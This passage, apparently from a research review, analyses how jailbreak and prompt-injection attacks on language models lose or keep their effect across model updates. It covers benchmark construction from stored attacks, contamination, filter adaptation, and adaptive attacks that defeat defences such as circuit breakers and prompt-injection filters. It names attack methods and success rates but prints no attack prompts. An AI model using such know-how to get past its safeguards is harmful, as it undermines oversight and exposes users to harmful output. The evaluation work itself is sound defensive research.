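| June 2023 | 41.3 | 67.1 | 99.7 | 61.4 | 100.0 |
| November 2023 | 41.6 | 10.3 | 47.7 | 16.2 | 86.7 |

Results barely changed between March and June. On the November snapshot, 39 of the 55 main prompts (about 71%) succeeded less than 10% of the time, although questions without a jailbreak were answered as often as before. The baseline-adjusted ASR therefore fell from +27.5 points in March to −31.3 in November, when questions without a jailbreak were four times as likely to be answered as those with a famous one added.

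If the model had only become more cautious about harmful questions, it would also have refused more of them when they were asked without a jailbreak prompt. Shen and colleagues also put harmless questions, such as a simple sum, into the jailbreak prompts that no longer worked, and the November snapshot still refused. They suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreak prompts. The evidence is equally consistent with a filter and with training on those prompts.

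Rewording the prompts made them partly effective again, which suggests that the safeguard depended on their wording. The best of six ways of rewording raised the average success rate from 10.3% to 38.8%. This may overstate the recovery, because the researchers tried several rewordings of each prompt and counted how many it took to beat the original. Rewording closed most of the gap between the jailbreaks and the bare questions, but on average the jailbreaks still succeeded less often, though a few worked very well.

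In the classification tests by Liu and colleagues, the November snapshot also often ignored the required answer format. Its accuracy on a sentiment task was 18.9%, compared with 87.4% for the June snapshot. Some elaborate role-play prompts may have failed because the model followed instructions badly. But poor instruction-following can't explain why it refused to do a sum, so a safeguard is still the likelier cause of most of the drop in attack success.

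### Searching again on each version

*All in How You Ask for It* (Takemoto, 2024) compared handwritten prompts with a search on the same three snapshots. The search has the model under test reword a harmful question more mildly, then sends it the result, trying up to 25 times per question. It succeeded on more than 80% of questions with every snapshot. The success rate of handwritten prompts fell from 77.2% in the March version to 66.1% in June and 51.3% in November.

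The handwritten prompts seem to have lost far less effectiveness here than in the study by Shen and colleagues, where average success fell by 85%. The main reason is probably that Takemoto tried 24 handwritten prompts on each question and counted a success if any of them worked. If each prompt still had a 10% chance of working and the attempts were independent, at least one of the 24 would work 92% of the time. The actual figure was 51.3%, which suggests that on some questions nearly all the prompts failed.

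The judges must also have differed in strictness. With no jailbreak, Shen and colleagues counted 41.6% of the November snapshot's replies as successes. Takemoto sent the same 390 questions to the same snapshot up to 25 times each and counted 34.4% of them as answered at least once. The rate for 25 attempts could hardly be lower than the rate for one if the judges were equally strict.

The steady 80% is good evidence that a search can keep working while old prompts fail. But the model under test also did the rewording, so each update changed both the attacker and the target. Better rewording could have offset greater resistance to attacks. Takemoto also didn't replay the March rewordings on the November snapshot, so we can't tell from this experiment whether machine-generated prompts keep working longer than handwritten ones.

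In fortnightly tests by Chu and colleagues, GPTFuzzer, PAIR and TAP kept working after most handwritten prompts had failed. The researchers may have searched for new prompts each time, so the tests can't show whether the earlier ones still worked. The change they saw in mid-February 2024 coincides with OpenAI's switch from the June 2023 snapshot to the January 2024 one. The switch skipped the November snapshot, which resisted the three automated attacks best in tests by Liu and colleagues. The June and January snapshots were both weaker, so it is plausible that the automated attacks did about as well after the switch as before.

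### Newer versions are not always harder to break

In *Robustness Over Time*, Liu and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT, Llama and Qwen models and found that resistance to jailbreaks didn't rise steadily in any family. Among four versions of GPT-4, the one from January 2024 rejected the most attacks of each type, but the next one, from April, rejected the fewest GPTFuzzer attacks. GPT-4o did improve, and its November 2024 version was generally the most resistant. The newest Qwen model was the hardest to attack among those with 7 billion parameters, but not among those with 32 billion.

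It is unclear whether these are results of replay or regeneration, and therefore how much they show about robustness. The overview describes generating attacks on substitute models and then testing them on every version, which would be replay. The section on jailbreaks describes refining prompts with the target's own replies, which would be regeneration. (The classification tests are clearly replays, since their questions came from existing collections.)

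One of the measures can also make an improvement look like a decline. The "performance drop rate" is

(rejection rate for bare requests − rejection rate under attack) / rejection rate for bare requests.

Suppose an old model rejects 50% of bare requests and 40% of attacks, and a new one rejects 98% and 60%. Attacks now succeed 40% of the time instead of 60%, yet the drop rate (the relative fall in rejections under attack) has risen from 20% to 39%. Liu and colleagues noticed this effect in the smaller Qwen models. Subtracting the baseline success rate also makes the new model look worse, since the attack adds 10 points on the old model and 38 on the new one. An evaluator comparing versions should therefore report the success rates with and without the attack as well as the difference.

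The Llama comparison has a different problem because a later version could appear less safe only by being better at following instructions. The first Llama models could predict text but were not trained to refuse, yet they rejected nearly all the bare requests. Probably they often failed to give a useful answer and the judge counted this as a rejection.

*Evolving Security in LLMs* (Wei, Shang and Bai, 2026) also found no steady improvement after testing each model with 500 prompts per attack. The table shows success rates for models of similar size.

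| Attack | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.1 | Mistral 7B v0.2 | Mistral 7B v0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher | 77% | 57% | 51% | 78% | 71% |
| GPTFuzzer | 16% | 89% | 88% | 91% | 97% |
| Jailbroken | 12% | 28% | 47% | 47% | 42% |
| ReNeLLM | 52% | 77% | 81% | 89% | 87% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that Llama 2 is safer than Llama 3.1 against every attack, but in their own results Llama 3.1 is safer against the cipher attack, which encodes the request. A retest with only that attack would show safety improving by 20 points from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, while a retest with only GPTFuzzer would show it declining by 73. The researchers call their attacks a fixed set but also describe GPTFuzzer and ReNeLLM as adapting to the target, so these figures too could come from either replaying old prompts or generating new ones.

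### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) provides the most recent evidence, testing three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. An attempt counted as a jailbreak if at least four of five judge models classified the reply as harmful.

| Attack | Claude Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six fixed obfuscation templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
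| PAP, one persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAP and TAP combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

The templates encode the request, split it up or wrap it in a standard role-play. They are the closest in the study to stored attacks, because only the request changes between uses. In nearly 47,000 attempts on each model, they succeeded 80 times on Opus 4.8 and 17 times on Fable 5. These rates are very low, but they don't show that the templates became less effective, because Franco tested no older model on which they had worked.

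For PAP and TAP, an attacker model wrote new prompts for each target, so those rows show how well regenerated attacks work. The combined success rate was three times as high on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5. With 15,652 attempts on each model, the difference isn't due to chance, but it might be due to a change of attacker, because a newer version of Qwen wrote the attacks on Fable 5.1 some months after an older version wrote those on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

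Franco acknowledges this and argues that a stronger attacker should have raised success about equally for both methods. According to the paper, the gap between the two Fable models was sixteenfold for PAP and "exactly zero" for TAP once only non-empty replies counted. The paper's tables instead show an eighteenfold gap for PAP, or fourteenfold among non-empty replies, and a rise from 9.7% to 12.1% for TAP among non-empty replies. A stronger attacker might also help PAP more than TAP, because PAP gets only one try and can't adjust to the target's reply.

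TAP's success on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% on Fable 5 to 5.5% on Fable 5.1. A stronger attacker should not have caused a fall, so the model evidently became more resistant in that category. This is a better argument than the first, but it doesn't show how much of the rise in other categories was due to the attacker.

Running the newer attacker on Fable 5 would separate the two causes, as Franco notes. An easier first step would be to replay the stored PAP prompts from each round on the other round's model, which is possible because PAP uses no feedback. If the newer prompts also did much better than the older ones on Fable 5, the attacker would account for a good part of the rise. If both sets did much better on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5, the change of model would account for a good part of it.

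Fable 5.1 also returned text more often than Fable 5, for 76.4% of the PAP and TAP prompts compared with 56.1%. An empty reply can't be harmful, so this accounts for part of the gap between their TAP results. Comparing only the non-empty replies is not quite fair either, because the models answered different sets of prompts, and Fable 5 may have left the most dangerous ones unanswered.

Versions are harder to compare when a model refuses and complies in the same reply. Franco read a sample of the confirmed jailbreaks and found that about a fifth began with a refusal or a warning and then supplied the harmful content. If one version does this more than another, a judge that relies mainly on the opening of each reply will get the difference between them wrong.

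Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, designed a judge to deal with text that obscures the answer. It splits a reply into pieces, keeps those that seem relevant to the original request, and refines the selection for as long as this score improves:

quality = relevance − β × (1 − conciseness).

The constant β sets the penalty for keeping unnecessary text. A final step checks whether the selected pieces fully answer the request. Huang and colleagues ran 11 attack methods on 60 requests, removed the obvious refusals and labelled 330 of the remaining replies by hand. Their judge matched 97.3% of these labels. All the replies came from GPT-4o mini, though, so the judge may be less accurate on replies from other models.

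### Do jailbreaks have a half-life?

These studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Success rates fell most when researchers replayed handwritten prompts that had circulated publicly, which a developer could collect and train against or block. The new searches by Takemoto and Franco gave the developer no fixed text to block, and their success rates held steady or rose. Results also depend on which versions a study compares. On GPT-3.5, attack success barely fell up to the June 2023 version, then collapsed. Wei and colleagues suggest that Llama 3.1 resisted attacks less well than Llama 2 because Meta had tried to balance safety against helpfulness.

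A half-life would require attacks to lose the same proportion of their success in every equal period:

success after time t = initial success × 2^(−t/h),

where h is the half-life. The results from Shen and colleagues don't fit this curve. Between the March and June snapshots, the 55 main prompts lost so little that their half-life would be nearly ten years. Between June and November, it would be 54 days. The bare questions cause another difficulty, because the curve falls towards zero and can't describe prompts that end up doing worse than no jailbreak at all.

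Time is also the wrong variable for measuring decay, because a snapshot's weights don't change as it ages. An attack on a snapshot should keep working until the provider changes something in the system around it, but may fail all at once on a newer version. The success of regenerated attacks rose from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, which would give a negative half-life. None of the studies followed a fixed set of machine-generated jailbreaks through several updates while also searching for new ones on each version, so there is no good estimate of how fast these jailbreaks lose their effect, even for a single model family.

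A more useful figure is the share of stored attacks that still work after a particular update. This is the transfer rate from the old snapshot to the new one, measured with fresh replies. The evaluator should report it with both version names, the success rate of regenerated attacks and the success rate of bare requests.

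## Building a safety benchmark from stored attacks

Evaluators keep stored attacks even though a model update may make them useless. If every model receives the same prompts, a difference between two scores can't be due to a longer or luckier search for one of the models. Testing a model on 500 saved prompts also requires only 500 replies and 500 verdicts, and anyone who has the prompts can repeat the test later.

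An evaluator building a benchmark from stored attacks has to choose the harmful requests, the source models, a rule for selecting prompts and a judge. She also has to decide who may see the prompts and when to retire them.

The rule for selecting attacks strongly affects a benchmark's scores. For MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, chose published attacks that represent different mechanisms. They tested eight open-weight systems on 264 requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% without the attacks to 18.65% with them. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, instead chose prompts that had already worked on several models, and their most effective set succeeded 81.8% of the time. The two studies also used different systems,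 requests and judges, but a set of proven prompts will normally score higher than a set of representative ones, so neither percentage measures how vulnerable language models are in general.

### How Jailbreak Distillation builds a set

Zhang and colleagues used 200 requests from HarmBench to run four attack procedures against four open "development models": Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and OLMo-2-7B. The procedures were TAP, PAP, AutoDAN-Turbo (which builds its own library of jailbreak strategies) and Adversarial Reasoning (which uses the source model's loss to guide its revisions). They pooled all the resulting prompts, checked which development models each prompt broke, and selected 500 prompts by one of three rules.

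RankBySuccess takes the prompts that break the most development models and settles ties at random. BestPerGoal goes through the requests in turn, each time picking the prompt that breaks the most models not already broken by its earlier picks for that request. CombinedSelection takes the best prompt for each request, then fills the remaining 300 places using RankBySuccess.

Finally, the researchers tested each set on ten models they had not used to build it, so lucky successes during selection did not inflate the results.

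In the table, "pairs separated" is the number of model pairs, out of 45, whose 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. "Requests answered" is the share of the original requests for which at least one prompt worked, averaged over the ten models.

| Set | Average ASR | Pairs separated | Requests answered | Requests included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare HarmBench requests | 18.4% | 34 | 18.4% | 100% |
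| HarmBench requests with DAN prompts | 27.4% | 34 | 42.1% | 97.5% |
| TAP prompts only | 52.4% | 39 | 66.1% | 98.5% |
| PAP prompts only | 69.9% | 35 | 76.2% | 98.5% |
| Random choice from the pool | 53.1% | 39 | 66.7% | 95.0% |
| RankBySuccess | 81.8% | 32 | 66.9% | 77.5% |
| BestPerGoal | 73.3% | 38 | 85.4% | 100% |
| CombinedSelection | 80.3% | 34 | 81.0% | 100% |

Random selection is the most informative baseline because it draws from the same pool as RankBySuccess. RankBySuccess beat it by 28.7 points, so testing prompts on several models and keeping the best can greatly improve transfer without changing the attacks. WildJailbreaks, an existing collection of machine-composed jailbreaks with its own requests, reached 63.2%.

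However, the most effective set separated the fewest pairs of models, 32, compared with 39 for the random choice and 34 for the bare requests. One of the ten models was a Llama 3 with "circuit breakers", a modification meant to interrupt harmful output, and the set succeeded on it only 7.0% of the time. If that figure comes from the same test, the average for the other nine was about 90%, which leaves little room for differences between them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. An evaluator who wants to rank models would do better with BestPerGoal, or even a random choice.

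RankBySuccess also left out 45 of the 200 requests, probably those the development models were best at refusing. CombinedSelection put them back and scored only 1.5 points lower.

The researchers built a second set from multi-message attacks. On this set, CombinedSelection reached 78.1% effectiveness, compared with 46.0% for random selection, and it also separated more pairs of models (36 versus 31). More effective attacks therefore don't always make models harder to tell apart.

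In a wider test, the single-message RankBySuccess set succeeded more than 60% of the time on each of 13 models, including GPT-4o and o1. On ten of them, it did better than its average on the development models, though Llama-2-7B lowers that average because it refuses unusually often. Seven of the 13 are larger, newer or further-trained relatives of the development models, so the other six are a stricter test of transfer. The 13 don't include the circuit-breaker model, so the result is evidence about ordinary safety training up to early 2025 rather than about every defence.

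The success rate on held-out models rose as Zhang and colleagues added development models and attack procedures. They also rebuilt the prompt set in several ways and compared how each version ranked the ten models. Doubling the set to 1,000 prompts reversed the order of one of the 45 pairs of models. Dropping one family of development models reversed two or three pairs, and rebuilding the set without any of its original prompts reversed four. The rankings therefore changed little, but the comparison doesn't show whether each model's score stayed the same.

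Holding out models does not protect against the judge's errors, because the same judge helped select the prompts and scored the final test. If the judge misclassifies some kind of empty answer as harmful, the selection rule will favour prompts that produce such answers, and the final test will repeat the error. A second judge for the final test, or human review of a sample of the replies, would help catch this.

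Zhang and colleagues propose renewing the set by adding new development models or attacks, or by rerunning the procedures with different random choices, and then selecting again. Adding a model means running every attack on it, and adding an attack means running it on every model. This takes mostly computing time rather than human work, and systems like Jailbreak Foundry can supply code for newly published attacks.

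### When one developer's models choose the prompts

A selection rule can make a developer look worse just because the evaluator used its models to choose the prompts. Suppose developers A, B and C have equally robust models, and an evaluator has a pool of 1,000 prompts. Of these, 100 break all three developers' models, 100 break only A's, 100 only B's, 100 only C's, and 600 break none. Every model therefore fails on 200 prompts.

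The evaluator selects 200 prompts with RankBySuccess, then tests them on models that she did not use for selection.

| Models used for selection | A's held-out models | B's held-out models | C's held-out models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| A's only | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| B's only | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| A's and B's | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| A's, B's and C's | 67% | 67% | 67% |

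When prompts are selected using only developer A's models, A appears twice as vulnerable as its competitors. Testing another of A's models doesn't remove this bias, because it shares the family's weaknesses. The evaluator needs to test held-out models from several developers and rebuild the set using different source models. If A's disadvantage disappears when the prompts are selected using B's models, it came from how the set was built. Using A's and B's models equally makes those two developers comparable with each other, but C still looks safer than it is.

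Zhang and colleagues ran such a test by removing both Llama models from the development set and rebuilding the benchmark. They then did the same for Gemma.

| Family removed | Model tested | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama-3.1-70B | 93.8% | 93.6% |
| Llama | Llama 3 with circuit breakers | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Gemma | Gemma-2-27B | 90.2% | 88.6% |
| Gemma | Gemma-3-12B | 97.4% | 96.8% |

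All four rates fell, which is consistent with a bias, but with 500 prompts such small changes could easily be due to chance. Three of the four models were also so vulnerable that any bias would have been hard to detect. The result may not hold for every selection rule. RankBySuccess favors prompts that break all the development models, whereas BestPerGoal adds prompts that break models the earlier selections did not, which makes it more likely to keep prompts that work on only one family.

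Writing new items around one model's failures can also bias a benchmark. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MobileJailBench*, added 50 such tasks to a benchmark for agents that operate mobile phones. On the first run, attacks succeeded in 96% of these tasks on Qwen3.5-122B, apparently the model whose failures inspired them, and in 36% to 82% on nine other models. But Qwen3.5-122B had already been the most vulnerable of the ten in an earlier group of tasks with hidden harmful instructions, where attacks succeeded 92.9% of the time, so writing tasks around its failures may have added little to its score. Writing another 50 tasks around a different model's failures could test this.

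Choosing source models from several developers may not give enough variety. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, changing the safety examples used in supervised fine-tuning altered which prompts worked on a model more than repeating the training with the same examples did. Nearly all of this shift was in machine-written prompts from WildJailbreak, while the pattern for human-written jailbreaks changed little. The test covered only three base models and two sets of safety data. Still, the same machine-written prompts might work best on all the source models trained on similar safety data, but not on a model trained on different data.

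### How a set ages

A set can lose its value in several ways, and they call for different repairs.

| What has happened | How an evaluator can detect it |
|---|---|
| Scores are near zero | Most models' confidence intervals overlap, although newly generated attacks still separate the models |
| The prompts have entered training data | New models resist the public prompts much better than fresh prompts from the same procedure |
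| A filter has learned the wording | Rewording restores success, or the template fails even with a harmless question |
| The requests no longer matter | Reviewers no longer agree that an answer would do harm, or developers now permit one |

When success rates are near zero, even a large set of prompts gives little evidence about which model is safer. If none of 500 prompts works, the true success rate could still be about 0.6%, so a model with a rate of 0.5% may look the same as one with a rate of 0.05%. Rates this low already occur in practice. PAP prompts succeeded 69.9% of the time on the ten models in Zhang and colleagues' main test, but Franco found a rate of only 0.42% on Fable 5, even with prompts newly written for that test. The two tests used different judges and requests, but a gap this large still matters.

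Detecting contamination, in which test prompts have entered a model's training data, requires comparing two sets of prompts. Suppose an evaluator published one set in January. She then makes a second set with the same requests, attack procedures, source models and selection rule, and keeps it private. She tests both sets on a model whose training ended before January and on one whose training ended later.

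| Model | Public set | Fresh set |
|---|---|---|
| Trained before publication | 40% | 41% |
| Trained after publication | 8% | 27% |
| Change | −32 points | −14 points |

The two sets are about equally strong against the older model. The newer model resists both better, but its improvement is 18 points larger on the public set. That difference is good evidence that the developer trained on the public prompts or blocked them. Rewording the prompts won't reliably distinguish training from blocking, because training on a text can also teach a model to refuse only that text. For an open model, the evaluator can rule out an outside filter by running the weights herself.

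A gap between scores on public and new prompts is hard to interpret unless both sets were made by the same procedure. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guardrail models, which classify prompts as safe or unsafe. Qwen3Guard-8B correctly classified 91.0% of the public prompts but only 33.8% of 145 new ones. The new prompts presented harmful requests as ordinary business or research questions, so they may have been harder, and Young acknowledges that the gap doesn't prove contamination.

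The public group also contained about 500 harmless prompts, and the new group only ten. This difference seems to explain the entire 26-point gap that Young reports for LlamaGuard-3-8B, a filter that lets nearly everything through. The paper's totals imply that it caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones. Qwen3Guard still shows a large gap after the same correction. It caught about 90% of the harmful prompts in the public group and 29% to 36% in the new one.

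Filters and jailbreaks also change in response to each other. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) combined 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dating from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and ran it on the rest. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. An evaluator who kept using a test set from the first month would have continued to report a miss rate of about 0.2%.

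The researchers then retrained the detector every week, using its own verdicts as labels. Retraining reduced the miss rate from 4% to 0.3% at a setting that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts. A filter can therefore learn new wording without further human labelling. This is a problem for anyone who replays a stored set through a live service, because the provider may use the prompts to train its filter.

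These figures probably make the task look easier than it is. People wrote all the jailbreaks, and Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers did not adapt to the detector. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks came from combining only 76 templates with different requests, so the detector often received a template it had already processed. A completely new kind of attack would be harder to learn from the detector's own verdicts.

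Piet and colleagues built a second method to detect new attacks. When a prompt gets a harmful reply, a program separates the jailbreak from the request and combines the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests. It flags the prompt if the replies contain at least five kinds of harm. This method missed more jailbreaks overall than the retrained detector, but it caught some unfamiliar ones that the detector had missed, including optimised suffixes. Evaluators could use the same substitution to investigate stored attacks that have stopped working. If a template fails with its original request but works with new ones, the developer has probably dealt with the request rather than the template.

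A model can also learn to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. Three of the larger systems tested by Maple and colleagues gave fewer unsafe replies to jailbreak prompts than to the same requests on their own. The researchers suggest that this kind of refusal may be the reason, but so may real robustness, errors by the judge, or failure to understand the altered prompts. Putting harmless questions into the same templates would help to distinguish these explanations.

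Requests can also go out of date. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) discusses benchmarks that ask AI agents to find flaws in software, where the tasks age as developers patch the flaws and people publish explanations of them. The paper notes that researchers kept using test data for intrusion detection for more than a decade, although it was obsolete within two years. A jailbreak benchmark with requests to exploit old software has the same problem. A model may still be right to refuse these requests, but a developer learns little about current risks from the refusals.

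### Keeping results comparable

Keeping the prompts private is the simplest protection against training on them. Maple and colleagues withhold the exact attacks, templates, code and judge details because developers could otherwise optimise against the attacks or the judge. They keep the complete records for authorised auditors, and so far a member organisation has reviewed the attack code. MLCommons' ordinary safety benchmark has a public practice set and a private official one. If the two are equally difficult, an unusually good score on the practice set would be a warning sign that the model had been trained on it.

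A private set keeps results comparable as long as the same organisation runs every test, but others can't add their own results and have to trust that the prompts and judge work as described. Keeping prompts private is harder with closed models, since sending a prompt to a hosted service reveals it to the provider. MLCommons avoided this in its first full release by testing only models with public weights.

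Scheduled regeneration deals better with stale prompts, but it makes scores from different editions hard to compare. If a model scores 40% on one edition and 30% on the next, the new prompts may just be weaker. The small changes in ranking that Zhang and colleagues found are reassuring for comparisons within an edition, but they don't make scores comparable from one year's edition to the next.

The rule for retiring prompts can change scores too. Suppose 300 of 500 prompts no longer work on any current model, and an evaluator removes them. If a model failed on 50 prompts, its failure rate rises from 10% to 25%, although neither the model nor the remaining prompts have changed. The evaluator should set the rule in advance and recalculate old scores on the prompts that remain.

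Abdelnabi and colleagues propose running security benchmarks like a consumer price index, which tracks the price of a basket of goods and updates the basket as people's purchases change. A security benchmark would similarly replace tasks as software and threats change, drawing new ones from recent sources while keeping some stable tasks for long-term comparison. Abdelnabi and colleagues have not tested the idea on jailbreaks, but statisticians join two baskets by pricing both in the same period, and this method also works for success rates.

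Suppose an evaluator tests models X and Y on the first edition, then Y and Z on the second.

| Model | First edition | Second edition |
|---|---|---|
| X | 40% | Not tested |
| Y | 30% | 45% |
| Z | Not tested | 39% |

Comparing X's 40% with Z's 39% would understate the progress, because the two scores come from different editions. Y did 10 points better than X on the first edition, and Z did 6 points better than Y on the second. Adding these differences puts Z 16 points ahead of X, which would correspond to about 24% on the first edition. Multiplying the ratios instead gives 26%. Both figures are estimates, since nobody tested Z on the first edition, and such estimates become less reliable with each further edition because the errors accumulate. The second edition might also contain attacks to which Y is unusually vulnerable, so it is better to link editions through several models, preferably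 open ones that nobody can withdraw.

Another way to link editions is to keep some of the old prompts, or all of them, as Wang and colleagues do. Each release of their benchmark contains every earlier task plus new ones that have passed checks, and the set stays fixed until the next release. Anyone can then compare models on the tasks they share. But if nobody retires old tasks, they make up most of the set, and the overall score changes slowly in response to new kinds of attack.

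A small core avoids this but gives less precise comparisons. With 100 core prompts and a success rate near 40%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. The core also must stay the same for years, which gives its prompts more time to leak. If success on the core drops sharply while success on fresh prompts from the original procedure hardly changes, the core has probably leaked, and the evaluator can no longer use it to compare newer models with older ones.

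## What a low score on a stored set shows

A model is robust if someone determined to jailbreak it will probably fail. Resisting 490 of 500 stored attacks doesn't show that a new model is robust, because a determined attacker will also try attacks outside that set.

### Why success and failure carry different weight

A single successful stored attack demonstrates a weakness, as long as the reply is really harmful and the model doesn't give it when the request is made without the attack. A failure shows only that this text failed on this model. Showing that no input breaks the model would require ruling out every possible input, so even 500 failures aren't enough.

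A larger stored set narrows the margin of error, but only for prompts like those it contains. An attacker has no reason to stick to those, and can keep changing a prompt until it works.

Low scores still count for something, and how much depends on how often a weak model would get one too:

odds of robustness after the test = odds before × P(low score | robust) / P(low score | weak).

Suppose a model is equally likely to be robust or weak before testing, and a robust model would get a low score 95% of the time. If the prompts are new and only 10% of weak models resist them, a low score raises the probability of robustness from 50% to about 90%. If the prompts have circulated for a year and 80% of weak models now resist them, the same score raises it only to 54%. A high score on the old prompts would lower the probability from 50% to 20%, so an old set can still help identify a weak model.

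### Adaptive when made, fixed once stored

An adaptive attack is tailored to the particular model or defence under test, using its replies or its design. PAIR is adaptive while it runs, because it rewrites each prompt in response to the model's last reply. When an evaluator stores the final prompt and replays it unchanged on a second model, the prompt is still tailored to the first, and the second may refuse for reasons that PAIR never encountered. Two papers can therefore both report a success rate for "PAIR" even though one measured the adaptive search and the other measured stored prompts.

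An attack that uses several messages isn't necessarily adaptive. *AI Security Leaderboard* includes attacks with follow-up messages but classes them as static, because the follow-ups are fixed and don't depend on the model's replies. The researchers left out every method that revises a prompt against a live target, so they claim to measure only "a minimal level of resilience against static attacks".

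Rerunning a standard attack procedure makes the test adaptive again, though perhaps only weakly. PAIR revises its prompts in response to refusals, but it isn't given any information about a filter the developer has placed in front of the model. An attacker who knows how the filter works can redesign the procedure to get around it, and a test of a defence has to account for such attackers.

### Twelve defences and attacks made for them

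*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 defences. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, typically after replaying known prompts or running a generic procedure on a small budget. Nasr and colleagues chose or adapted an attack for each defence, gave it a large budget and checked the successes by hand. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

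Only two of the 12 are mainly defences against jailbreaks: RPO, which adds a protective text to the prompt, and circuit-breaker training, which Zhang and colleagues also tested with stored prompts. On HarmBench requests, the new attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% against circuit breakers. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the most effective stored set had succeeded on a circuit-breaker model only 7.0% of the time. An evaluator who had seen only that score would have thought the model very robust.

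Schwinn and Geisler had already broken the same defence. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), they reached 100% on both published circuit-breaker models after making just three changes to an attack from the original evaluation. Their attack alters numbers inside the model, so it requires access to the weights and doesn't produce a prompt to store.

The other ten defences are against prompt injection, the kind of attack that Hofer and colleagues used on agents. Their success rates say little about jailbreak rates, but the results show clearly how fixed and adaptive tests can disagree. For eight of the defences, Nasr and colleagues used AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks for agents. It comes with a fixed attack template, which they compared with a search of up to 800 queries per scenario. The table gives their success rates for seven defences on two models. (The eighth, MetaSecAlign,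 is a specially trained model, on which the template succeeded 5% of the time and the search 96%.)

| Defence | What it does | Gemini 2.5 Pro, template | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, template | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the agent may trust | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
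| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | Compares two runs of the agent | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so anyone who added one of these defences and reported a 0% success rate would have learned nothing about the defence. The search still succeeded against the model in three-quarters of the scenarios.

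The zeros also hide any benefit from the defences. On GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded 47% of the time with Spotlighting and 75% without it. Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences of this type offer no improvement, which fits their results on the other three models better. They ran one search per scenario and say that results vary a lot between runs, so part of the 28-point difference may be due to chance. PIGuard lowered the search's success on Gemini from 100% to 71%, but the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed also fell, from 74% to 39%. A defence can reduce successful attacks just by making the agent less useful, so a test of a defence has to include ordinary tasks.

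Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In the 29 scenarios tested with both human attacks and the search, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% and the template in none. The human result therefore measures what a crowd can do, and the success rate of individual submissions was often below 1%.

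The study shows that a defence can score near zero on fixed attacks and still be almost completely vulnerable. It doesn't estimate how often published defences fail in general, because Nasr and colleagues picked the defences. They left out designs in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any outside text, since the attacks would have been bound to fail in most of the scenarios. They also warn against comparing the rates of different defences, because the benchmarks and attacks differed.

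### The gaps measured in 2026

Later studies have measured the difference between fixed and adaptive attacks, and their results vary widely. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, tested seven defences against prompt injection on two small open models. For each defence, they took the highest success rate among five fixed attacks and the highest among six adaptive ones. On Qwen3-4B, these rates averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones across the seven defences. On Llama-3.1-8B, the averages were 12.4% and 23.9%.

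These averages hide large differences between defences. On Qwen3-4B, switching from fixed to adaptive attacks raised the highest attack success rate from 5.7% to 50.0% against PIGuard, but only from 25.5% to 27.5% against Prompt Sandwiching. Someone choosing between the two based on the fixed attacks would have picked PIGuard, which did much worse against the adaptive ones.

*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct comparison for jailbreaks. It reports that a guard able to reduce a fixed attack's success rate to near zero still failed in roughly one episode in three when the attacker adapted, but this combines results from two guards. With Llama Guard 3 in front of DeepSeek V4 Flash, 2.8% of HarmBench requests succeeded, but those were bare requests with no jailbreak. Stored prompts from procedures such as GCG, PAIR and TAP succeeded 8.2% of the time, and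 X-Teaming, an adaptive attack that holds a conversation with the target, succeeded 39.9% of the time. The "one in three" fits the other guard, SafeHarbor, against which X-Teaming succeeded 35.2% of the time, stored prompts 9.6% and bare requests 15.0%. A second adaptive attack, AutoDAN-Turbo, got past both guards more than 93% of the time.

Part of these increases has nothing to do with the defences, because the adaptive attacks were also stronger on undefended models. To separate the two effects, we can calculate how much a defence reduces each kind of attack:

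protection = success rate without the defence − success rate with it.

| Test | Fixed attacks, without and with defence | Adaptive attacks, without and with defence | Protection, fixed to adaptive |
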